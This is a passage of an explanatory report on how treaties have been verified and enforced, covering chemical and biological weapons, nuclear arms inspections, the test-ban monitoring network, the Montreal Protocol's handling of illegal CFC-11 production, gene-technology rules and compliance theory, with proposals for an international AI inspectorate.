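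The treaty's main achievement is the destruction of the stockpiles that members declared. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent, most of it Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its share in 2017. The United States destroyed its last weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in July 2023, eleven years after the final extended deadline. Inspectors verified the destruction, but they could verify only what governments had declared. In 2018, after Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, and Britain held Russia responsible.

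### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia helped arrange Syria's accession as the alternative. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships had taken out of the country by June 2014, during its civil war.

OPCW specialists kept finding gaps and contradictions in Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons. Investigators from the OPCW and the UN also blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate in the UN Security Council. No country has a veto in the OPCW, so its members were able to give the organisation its own authority to identify attackers in 2018 and to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021. These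 measures did not force Syria to hand over the missing weapons.

Inspectors had rightly doubted Syria's chemical weapons declaration for a decade, but it was completed only after President Assad fell in December 2024. The new authorities had no reason to protect their predecessor's secrets. In August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Syria had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria's state news agency reported that the OPCW restored the country's rights in July (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*) and that a first chemical missile was destroyed in November (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

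### Why the two treaties ended so differently

One explanation is that chemical weapons are physically easier to inspect for than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which requires a factory, a supply of ingredients and storage. Germs multiply, so a small sample can seed a large batch in equipment that vaccine makers also use, and a violator could destroy the batch before inspectors arrived. Many of the relevant germs also occur in nature, so finding one is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than finding sarin.

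Inspections in Iraq showed that biological verification was possible but slow. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors there had far wider powers than any protocol would have granted, yet they needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. Their best evidence was that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and could not account for much of it.

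The physical explanation does not explain why governments dropped inspection in 1972 without seriously testing it. By the time they finished the chemical convention, the Soviet Union had accepted inspectors, the Cold War was over, and Iraq had used poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population. The two countries with the largest stockpiles had already agreed to destroy most of them, and each wanted to see the other do so. Chemical companies helped design and test the inspections, partly because the treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out. American drug companies had no comparable incentive and were wary of the biological protocol.

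Inspection was also harder to add to the biological convention because its members already had the ban. They saw inspection as a new burden, and a single government could block it. Members of the chemical convention, by contrast, had to accept inspection to get the ban.

### From satellites to inspectors at the factory gate

The Soviet Union changed its mind about inspectors during its missile talks with the United States. The two countries' first strategic arms agreements, in 1972, relied on "national technical means", which meant satellites and other equipment that each side ran for itself. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide the weapons being monitored. Because satellites could photograph missile silos and submarine launch tubes, the negotiators set limits on those and not on warheads.

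Satellites were fairly good at detecting large, fixed objects. In 1983, American satellites spotted a Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow it, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation. Satellites were much worse at counting missiles carried on trucks or stored in warehouses.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, many of which were mobile. Inspectors therefore checked the initial declarations at each base, watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles, and returned at short notice to look for any that remained. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes the most intrusive arrangement, in which thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen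 years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled the banned SS-20, and satellite images could not show which of the two was inside a closed container.

Mikhail Gorbachev's willingness to open Soviet sites made this possible, but it also embarrassed the United States, whose negotiators had demanded inspections at any time and in any place. When the Soviets seemed ready to agree, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and defence companies realised what Soviet inspectors might see at American sites, and the United States settled for inspections at a list of named sites.

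The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended inspection to long-range missiles and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains that satellites still supplied most of the information, while data exchanges and inspections let each side confirm it. The American standard was "effective" verification, which meant detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. A few hidden missiles might not be significant among thousands, but they could matter a great deal under a total ban. Both sides met in a standing commission to address compliance questions. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) credits such bodies with settling many technical issues.

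### The end of New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each under its counting rules. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The hosts then opened the missile's nose, keeping the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design.

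The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation and tied its return to an end to American support for Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that Russia also stopped sending data and notifications, and that the United States followed. Both governments could still watch silos and submarines by satellite, but neither could inspect the other's missiles to count the warheads. The treaty's limits stayed legally in force for three years with almost none of its verification working, until it expired in February 2026.

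Russia stopped cooperating because of a war unrelated to warhead counts, not because the inspections had failed technically. No measuring technique could have prevented this. Verification can reassure governments that want to keep an agreement, but it gives others little reason to stay.

President Trump has called for a "modernized" treaty that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It repeated a sentence from 1985, "a nuclear war cannot be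 won and must never be fought". After half a century of limits and more than twenty years of inspections, the largest nuclear powers now have only a declaration and a forum for dialogue.

### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

Scientists built the means of verifying limits on nuclear tests before governments had agreed on the law. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from outside the country, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union offered three.

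In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a group of scientific experts to work out how countries could pool their earthquake records. The group had no treaty to verify, but it designed common data formats and ran three increasingly demanding international trials, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. When governments negotiated a complete ban on nuclear tests between 1994 and 1996, they already had a tested system to include in it.

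The network is designed to have 337 facilities. Most detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, or very low-pitched sound in the air. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake usually comes from rock sliding along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of seismic waves. Seismometers can't be used to distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size, so other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network was only partly complete when North Korea conducted its first test in October 2006, but it recorded the blast, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon. The network has recorded all five North Korean tests since then.

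The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force. It needs ratification by all 44 listed countries that had nuclear reactors at the time. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, while the United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed but not ratified. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Better monitoring removed one objection to the treaty but not the others. When the US Senate rejected it in 1999, opponents doubted that monitoring could detect very small tests and also wanted to keep the option of testing American warheads.

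The early technical work still gave governments a system they could adopt in two years of talks, and any country that tests a weapon of normal size now expects the world to know within hours. The United States alleges that China has resumed testing, and officials from the two countries have met quietly to discuss it, the Arms Control Association reports. But the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it enters into force, so neither country can ask treaty inspectors to visit the test site.

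### Do more dangerous weapons get stronger checks?

Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre have built a database of arms control agreements since 1817, which makes it possible to study more than the famous cases. One of its datasets breaks treaties down into 99 separate verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015, such as a right to inspect a particular kind of site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33 treaties behind these mechanisms, while *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 31 agreements. Both analyses came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and are preliminary.

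The coding records whether inspectors come from another member state, a body the treaty created, or an existing organisation. It also records whether they have access to particular items or a whole area. Finally, it records the purpose of the inspection, which can be to check a first declaration or a later update, to confirm that a state has finished a required task, or to follow up a challenge.

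| Who inspects | Two-country agreements (61 mechanisms) | Agreements among more countries (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| Another member state | 95% | 53% |
| A body created by the treaty | 5% (with existing bodies) | 26% |
| An existing outside body | Included above | 21% |

International bodies account for only 21 of the 99 mechanisms, but for 9 of the 13 that deal with challenges. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters when relations are hostile. It may instead reflect the kinds of treaty that include challenges. A count of clauses also does not show whether anyone used them. The chemical convention's best-known clause, which allows challenge inspections, would count in full even if no one had ever used it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that international inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting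 each other do. All ten promises not to interfere with satellites and similar equipment are in two-country treaties.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues asked whether governments design stronger checks for more dangerous weapons. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. START scored 58.7, New START 56.8 and the INF Treaty 53.7, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. They conclude that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. Two rivals of similar strength could each insist on seeing what the other saw, but treaties with more than a hundred members rarely have that symmetry.

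The broad pattern is believable, but the individual scores are not very reliable. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 scored 17.4, slightly below the biological convention, even though it lets members' observers enter any station in Antarctica at any time, and they regularly do. The scores also reflect only a treaty's text, so New START would have kept its 56.8 through the years without inspections.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined the full set of 128 agreements and found that nearly 40 percent have no oversight of any kind. They also found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. A count like this is a poor measure of how much of the world's weaponry goes unchecked, because it gives a nineteenth-century deal between two countries the same weight as the NPT. The drop after the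 1990s is harder to dismiss. For example, the 2002 treaty in which the United States and Russia promised further warhead cuts had no verification measures of its own and relied on those in START.

### A three-layer inspectorate for AI

Andersson Sundén and colleagues use the data to propose an inspectorate for a future AI treaty, without addressing whether governments would agree to one. The new organisation would follow the OPCW's model, with monitoring inspired by the test-ban network. The main layer would be continuous monitoring for unusual activity, using power-grid data, chip exports, patterns of cloud use, and readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would also visit sites where something looked wrong or a member requested a visit, and would routinely visit the largest sites. Finally, a suspicious pattern of computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that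 no government would have to make the accusation.

The automatic trigger is the best idea in the proposal because it addresses the main reason chemical challenge inspections have gone unused. Politics would still affect the process, since governments would have to agree on the threshold and could set it so high that nothing ever crossed it. They would also have to tolerate false alarms.

The comparison with the test-ban network is weaker. A nuclear explosion sends out waves that its owner cannot switch off and that reveal what happened. A data centre's electricity use shows that it is busy, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, as the proposal acknowledges. The proposal also expects difficulty recruiting inspectors, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection rules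 would also need constant revision, since AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical convention's procedures from 1997 have largely remained in place.

Chennery and colleagues interpret the same data more cautiously. For near-term agreements, they would start with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee AI laboratories, while preparing an international inspectorate. This fits the missile treaties, under which two governments with equal reasons to worry sent inspectors into each other's factories. But a bilateral arrangement would leave every other country relying on what the two governments chose to share.

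## Ozone chemicals and gene technology, 1974 to 2021

Arms control treaties mostly restrain governments' own armed forces. To protect the ozone layer, governments had to restrain chemical companies, much as an AI agreement would have to restrain AI companies. They began with a vague convention in 1985, and by 2010 reported production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals had ended worldwide, without any international inspectors. Genetic engineering also began to worry scientists in the early 1970s. Countries quickly developed their own rules for it, but made much less progress on international ones.

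### A convention without limits

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and made the bubbles in insulating foam. Industry liked them because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability also made them dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The reactions that destroy ozone keep releasing the chlorine, so each atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone protects people and crops from ultraviolet radiation.

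The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community instead capped its capacity to produce CFCs, at a level that left its companies room to grow. When treaty talks began in 1982, each side proposed the rule it already had.

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Its members promised to take "appropriate measures", within their means and capabilities, against activities that harmed or were likely to harm the ozone layer. The text, reproduced by the Centre for International Law as *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), is more definite about research, shared observations and regular meetings. It also allows those meetings to adopt protocols, and two thirds of a protocol's members to amend it if consensus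 fails. An outsider would have struggled to show that a government was breaking the convention, but it gave the next negotiators a secretariat and an agreed way to add limits.

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s. An American satellite had recorded the same drop, but its software had flagged the low readings as probable errors.

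Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while scientists were still flying instruments into the ozone hole to find its cause. For this reason, Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the hole's influence on the talks, though it is often credited with producing the protocol. The hole did alarm the public, and once researchers confirmed that chlorine was responsible, it became a strong argument for deeper cuts.

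### Cuts that members could tighten

The first limits were modest. *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the original text as published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, required industrialised countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it to 20 percent below those levels from mid-1993 and to half of them from mid-1998. For three halons used in fire extinguishers, it required only a freeze.

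The protocol defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so officials can measure it at factories and ports without tracking millions of refrigerators. It also weights each chemical by the damage it does to the ozone layer. CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and CFC-113, a solvent, has a weight of 0.8, so a country could use 1,000 tonnes more CFC-113 if it used 800 tonnes less CFC-11. Because each country could make these trade-offs itself, governments no longer had to agree on which products to ban.

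To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from states or regional bodies that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption in 1986 of the chemicals it controlled. This ensured that the large consumers had joined, but unlike the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, the protocol named no country whose refusal would block it. It took effect on schedule in January 1989.

Members can also tighten the limits on listed chemicals without a new treaty. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it represents at least half of the members' consumption. The decision normally takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a chemical to the list requires an amendment, which each government must ratify.

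Members used these powers quickly. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the controls to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacements for CFCs that don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

The Montreal Protocol requires expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years. Some panel members are engineers from the industries concerned, who can judge whether there is a workable alternative for a particular use, such as cleaning circuit boards. The panels report to a meeting that can change binding limits, while the newer scientific panels on AI have no such meeting to report to.

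### Why companies and governments joined

A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. American producers had reason to prefer an international limit to a national one, because a national limit would have left their European rivals free to expand.

Substitutes were less ready than some accounts of the ozone treaty suggest. Spray cans could use other gases, but refrigerators and many foams needed chemicals that companies had identified in the 1970s and had not thought worth producing. The treaty's schedule of cuts guaranteed a market for these chemicals, which the established producers were well placed to supply. Because the companies did not have to give up their whole business, ozone is an easier case than a technology whose makers would have nothing else to sell.

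The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of its taking effect, and later the products that contained them. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their own consumption. A non-member could escape the import bans by showing that it met the protocol's limits. The trade rules also put pressure on existing members. The Global Atmosphere Division, a British government office, warned in a memo that members would count as non-members for the chemicals added by the London Amendment if they failed to ratify it or submit the required data.

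Imports and exports now require licences, as the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* explains. A legal shipment should therefore leave records in both countries that officials can compare.

Poorer countries had used few CFCs and saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer ones had caused. The 1987 protocol gave them ten extra years, during which they could use up to 0.3 kg per person a year. For China, with about 1.1 billion people, that came to about 330,000 tonnes, close to a third of world use in 1986. The protocol could not work if China and India stayed out or increased their use to that limit. In London, the industrialised countries agreed to a Multilateral Fund that would pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every country did.

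### A compliance procedure that starts with help

Near the end of the 1987 talks, the United States proposed a detailed procedure for handling violations. Some Europeans thought the Americans were trying to clutter the agenda, and the negotiators postponed the question, as Victor (1996) recounts in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*. The protocol's members created an Implementation Committee in 1990 and settled its final form, as a ten-member body, in 1992.

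A country can report its own difficulties to the committee, or raise concerns about another country by writing to the treaty's secretariat with supporting information. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), the secretariat must forward the complaint to the accused country within two weeks. The committee discusses the case and makes recommendations, and the full meeting of members decides. UNEP's *Indicative list of measures* (1991) starts with assistance, including money, training and help collecting data, followed by cautions and then suspension of rights under the treaty.

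Most early cases were about missing reports. By the end of 1995 the committee had invited 16 countries to explain why they kept failing to send data. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought data to the meeting or sent some shortly before. A threat to withdraw Mauritania's money from the fund worked almost immediately.

Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland disclosed in 1995 that they expected to miss their targets. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine faced the most expensive changes, and an international environmental fund made its aid to them conditional on the committee's approval of a plan to comply. Russia closed its last CFC plants in 2000, almost five years late. A punitive system might have given these governments a reason to hide the problem.

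Some members had another reason to prefer a gentle procedure. They doubted they could meet strict limits and did not want a powerful committee judging them. The committee could question a country that sent no figures, but Victor noted that it had done little to check whether the figures it received were accurate.

### The return of CFC-11

By 2010 countries were reporting almost no CFC production. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked CFC-11, but as that stock ran down, the amount in the air should have fallen faster each year. Instead, the decline slowed by about half after 2012, according to *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018). The paper estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from an average of 54,000 tonnes in 2002–2012.

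A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. A CFC-11 molecule lasts about 57.5 years, so the atmosphere destroys roughly 1/57.5 of its stock each year. In 2016 the stock was around 5.3 million tonnes, so about 92,000 tonnes were destroyed. Yet the measured concentration was falling by only one part per trillion a year, or about 23,000 tonnes. Emissions from the ground must have replaced the other 69,000 tonnes, close to the 67,000 that Montzka and colleagues estimated.

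Changing winds could explain part of the slowdown, because they affect how quickly CFC-11 reaches the heights where sunlight destroys it. Montzka and colleagues ran atmospheric models and concluded that the true increase in emissions might be as little as half their estimate, but that winds could not account for the whole slowdown. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by half, which suggested a northern source. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air rich in CFC-11 had begun to contain more of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Leaks from old foam were an unlikely cause because the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years, which left unreported new production as the remaining explanation.

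The study, published in May 2018, pointed to eastern Asia but did not name a country. By June 25, UN Environment (2018) was reporting that investigations by the *New York Times* and a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), had identified eight factories in China. The EIA said in *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China* that 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed using the chemical to make foam.

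The treaty may have added to the temptation. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes EIA's theory that legal foam ingredients became more expensive from 2013 because China was phasing out a replacement chemical, as the protocol's next round of cuts required. New building standards were increasing demand for foam at about the same time.

At a treaty meeting that July, China's delegation praised the scientists and condemned EIA's "baseless accusations". Japan warned that it might struggle to keep up its payments to the Multilateral Fund if developing countries were still producing CFCs. Between August and October, Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies. They found CFC-11 at ten of them, and 29.9 tonnes of it at two illegal production sites.

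In May 2019, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, by Rigby, Park and colleagues, used measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma to trace polluted air back to its source. It found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. A seizure can't be compared directly with yearly emissions, but the 29.9 tonnes seized were so little beside this increase that China's inspectors had clearly found only a small part of the problem.

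Emissions then fell sharply. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reported a drop of 18,000 tonnes, give or take 6,000, in a single year. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) shows the global estimates alongside those for eastern China. The global figures include a correction for winds, so they differ slightly from those published in 2018.

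| Period | World emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Elevated years (2014–2018 for the world, 2014–2017 for eastern China) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the global fall, plus or minus 30 percentage points. The most likely cause is tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere. The fall came before the pandemic, so a slower economy does not explain it.

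### What national reporting had missed

China's oversight covered the producers it knew about. Yang describes around 50 registered companies that worked under quotas and frequent inspections. The illegal plants were small and unregistered, and they sold to some of the many small firms that make foam. Once a supplier had blended CFC-11 into the other ingredients, inspectors needed a chemical test to find it. Officials had no equipment or procedure for such tests because they did not expect anyone to go back to CFCs. China later acknowledged that its monitoring was extremely weak.

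Climate Home News reported in *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* that EIA had found a 2016 government document suggesting that authorities in Shandong knew of large-scale illegal activity.

Air measurements could reveal the unregistered companies because CFC-11 spreads around the world whether or not anyone declares it. Checking the registered companies' books more carefully would not have revealed them, just as better accounting at Iraq's declared nuclear plants would not have revealed its secret ones. The measurements came from NOAA, an American government agency, and AGAGE, an international research network. Neither has an inspection role under the treaty, and one member government was alarmed that outsiders had caught the violation.

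Montzka said the protocol appeared to have passed "a major test", according to CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado. The Environmental Investigation Agency was much more critical, arguing in *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* that the compliance system was inadequate. Both views have some merit. Emissions returned to their earlier level within about a year of the discovery, but the discovery came some five years after they began to rise. China faced no formal finding or penalty, which probably made it easier for it to cooperate.

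Much of the illegal CFC-11 is still inside foam. Montzka and colleagues estimated that unreported production averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018 and added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the amount stored in products. The second range is wide because no one knows how much escaped while companies were making the foam. If production has stopped, the damage to the ozone layer should be limited.

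Nobody has located the rest of the extra emissions, because large parts of Asia, Africa and South America have few monitoring stations. The atmospheric scientist Ray Weiss said in a University of Bristol (2021) announcement that members were taking steps to expand measurements. Progress has been slow. Members approved $400,000 in 2024 to assess possible sites for stations, according to Yang.

### From Asilomar to national guidelines

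Genetic engineering had no equivalent of the shared atmosphere, where one country's instruments can detect another's violations. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a form of *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on some of the riskiest experiments.

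About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. Laboratories would use physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. A few experiments, including work with highly dangerous germs, would have to wait.

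The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. They defined four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and required universities to set up safety committees. The NIH paid for much of American biology, so it could enforce the guidelines by threatening to withdraw grants. After Martin Cline of the University of California tried gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy in 1980 without the required approval at home, the NIH took away some of his funding.

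The guidelines did not bind private companies that took no federal money, though many said they would follow them. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone but passed none, partly because the danger was starting to look smaller. Bacteria with added genes had not spread disease, as people had feared they would, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. Other countries wrote their own rules, and Britain made it compulsory that year to notify the authorities of such experiments.

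Scientists' self-restraint easily became national oversight because governments and scientists wanted much the same thing. An accident would hurt a laboratory's own staff and neighbours first, so each government had a reason to supervise its laboratories whatever others did. The scientists wanted to resume work without frightening the public, and an agency could withhold their funding. None of this required countries to check each other. Governments worried that strict rules would drive research abroad, but as rules loosened everywhere, they had less reason to suspect each other of cheating.

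### A trade treaty without inspectors

Governments eventually wrote an international agreement on trade in modified organisms, the Cartagena Protocol of 2000. It is a protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992, so negotiators again began with a framework and added specific rules later. Before the first shipment of a living modified organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting, the importing country must receive notice. The country then has 270 days to decide, based on a risk assessment, whether to allow the import, and it may refuse even if the science is uncertain.

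Crops for food, animal feed or processing make up most of the trade but face lighter rules. A government that approves such a crop at home must report it to a shared database, and importing countries can set their own conditions. The protocol leaves laboratory work largely to national law. Its compliance committee has no inspectors and relies mainly on national reports. Like the ozone committee, it starts by offering advice and assistance.

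The protocol also lacks the ozone treaty's main incentive to join. Members may trade in modified organisms with non-members as long as this is consistent with the protocol's aims, so exporters lose little by staying out. The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, all major crop exporters, never joined.

Outsiders can test some goods that cross a border for genetic modification, because a modified plant carries altered DNA. In September 2000, campaigners who had paid a laboratory to test taco shells from American shops announced that the shells contained StarLink, a modified maize approved only for animal feed. The manufacturer recalled the shells. Such tests can check products that reach a shop or a port, but not what a closed laboratory is doing.

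Weapons gave governments more reason to distrust each other than any other use of genetic engineering, but the organisers of Asilomar had kept the subject off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended the meeting while their government was building up Biopreparat, partly to apply the new techniques to germ warfare. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the meeting, covered such weapons but also had no inspectors.

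## Whether treaties change what states do: the evidence from 1993 to 2022

Most governments kept to the Montreal Protocol under a compliance procedure that began with offers of help. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on a huge scale and faced almost no penalty. Individual cases like these can be used to argue either that treaties work or that they don't, so in the 1990s researchers began looking for more general evidence. They first debated why states comply, and then whether treaties cause much of that compliance.

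### Management or enforcement

According to the management theory of compliance, governments usually intend to keep the treaties they sign. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, pointed out that officials don't have time to keep recalculating whether a treaty is worth obeying, so they follow the rule unless someone makes a strong case for breaking it. Governments can also refuse to sign treaties that go against their interests, and most feel some obligation to obey the law.

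Chayes and Chayes presented this as a useful assumption because they thought nobody could measure the overall rate of compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a percentage.

Chayes and Chayes argued that when states do fail to comply with a treaty, deliberate cheating is seldom the reason. Sometimes the text is unclear. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required certain radars to be on the "periphery" of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 km from the border, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this encouraged the Soviets to build the Krasnoyarsk radar, about 700 km from the nearest border.

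Other governments lack the capacity to comply. Any country can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but one that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 percent has to change what power companies and drivers do. That takes laws, money, technical knowledge and often a lot of time. Under this theory, the best ways to improve compliance are therefore clearer rules, ways to settle disputes, practical help and more openness. Sanctions are rarely useful, in this view, because they are expensive and hard to organise.

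Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally high but asked how much the treaties had required. Compliance can be high because a treaty requires little, just as a school orchestra that rehearses less can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music. Downs and his co-authors defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and argued that deep treaties need enforcement.

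Many well-known treaties were shallow by this measure. The SALT II arms agreement of 1979 allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly what both sides already planned. As trade rules became deeper, their enforcement became stronger. The old trade agreement, the GATT, allowed an accused country to veto a ruling against itself. The World Trade Organization removed that veto in the 1990s, when its members took on more demanding commitments.

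Both sides cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and ships routinely exceeded the limits. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, as management theorists would recommend. But a port could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule made violations both easier to detect and more expensive, so the case cannot show which change mattered more.

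The missile treaties of 1987 and 1991 are harder for the enforcement theory to explain because they made deep cuts without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody knows what it would have done without the treaties. They also conceded that new technology, prices and ideas had produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

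### When cheating pays

The case for enforcement rests on comparing what a country gains by cheating with what it loses if caught. Suppose two countries agree to limit a technology, and the agreement is worth 15 units a year to each while both comply. A country that secretly breaks the limit for a year gains another 9 units. If the other country finds out, it stops cooperating for two years, and the cheater loses 30 units.

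Let G be the gain from cheating, L the loss if caught, and p the chance of getting caught. If the cheater keeps its gain either way, cheating pays on average when G is greater than p × L. To deter it, the chance of detection must satisfy:

p > G / L

In this example, the gain divided by the loss is 9/30, so the partner needs more than a 30 percent chance of detecting the violation. The IAEA's lower inspection target, a 20 percent chance of detection, would be enough only if the loss were more than five times the gain.

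Downs and colleagues assumed that as limits tighten, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. The invented figures below follow that pattern.

| Agreement | Yearly benefit | Gain from cheating | Loss of two years' benefit | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 10 | 2 | 20 | Over 10% |
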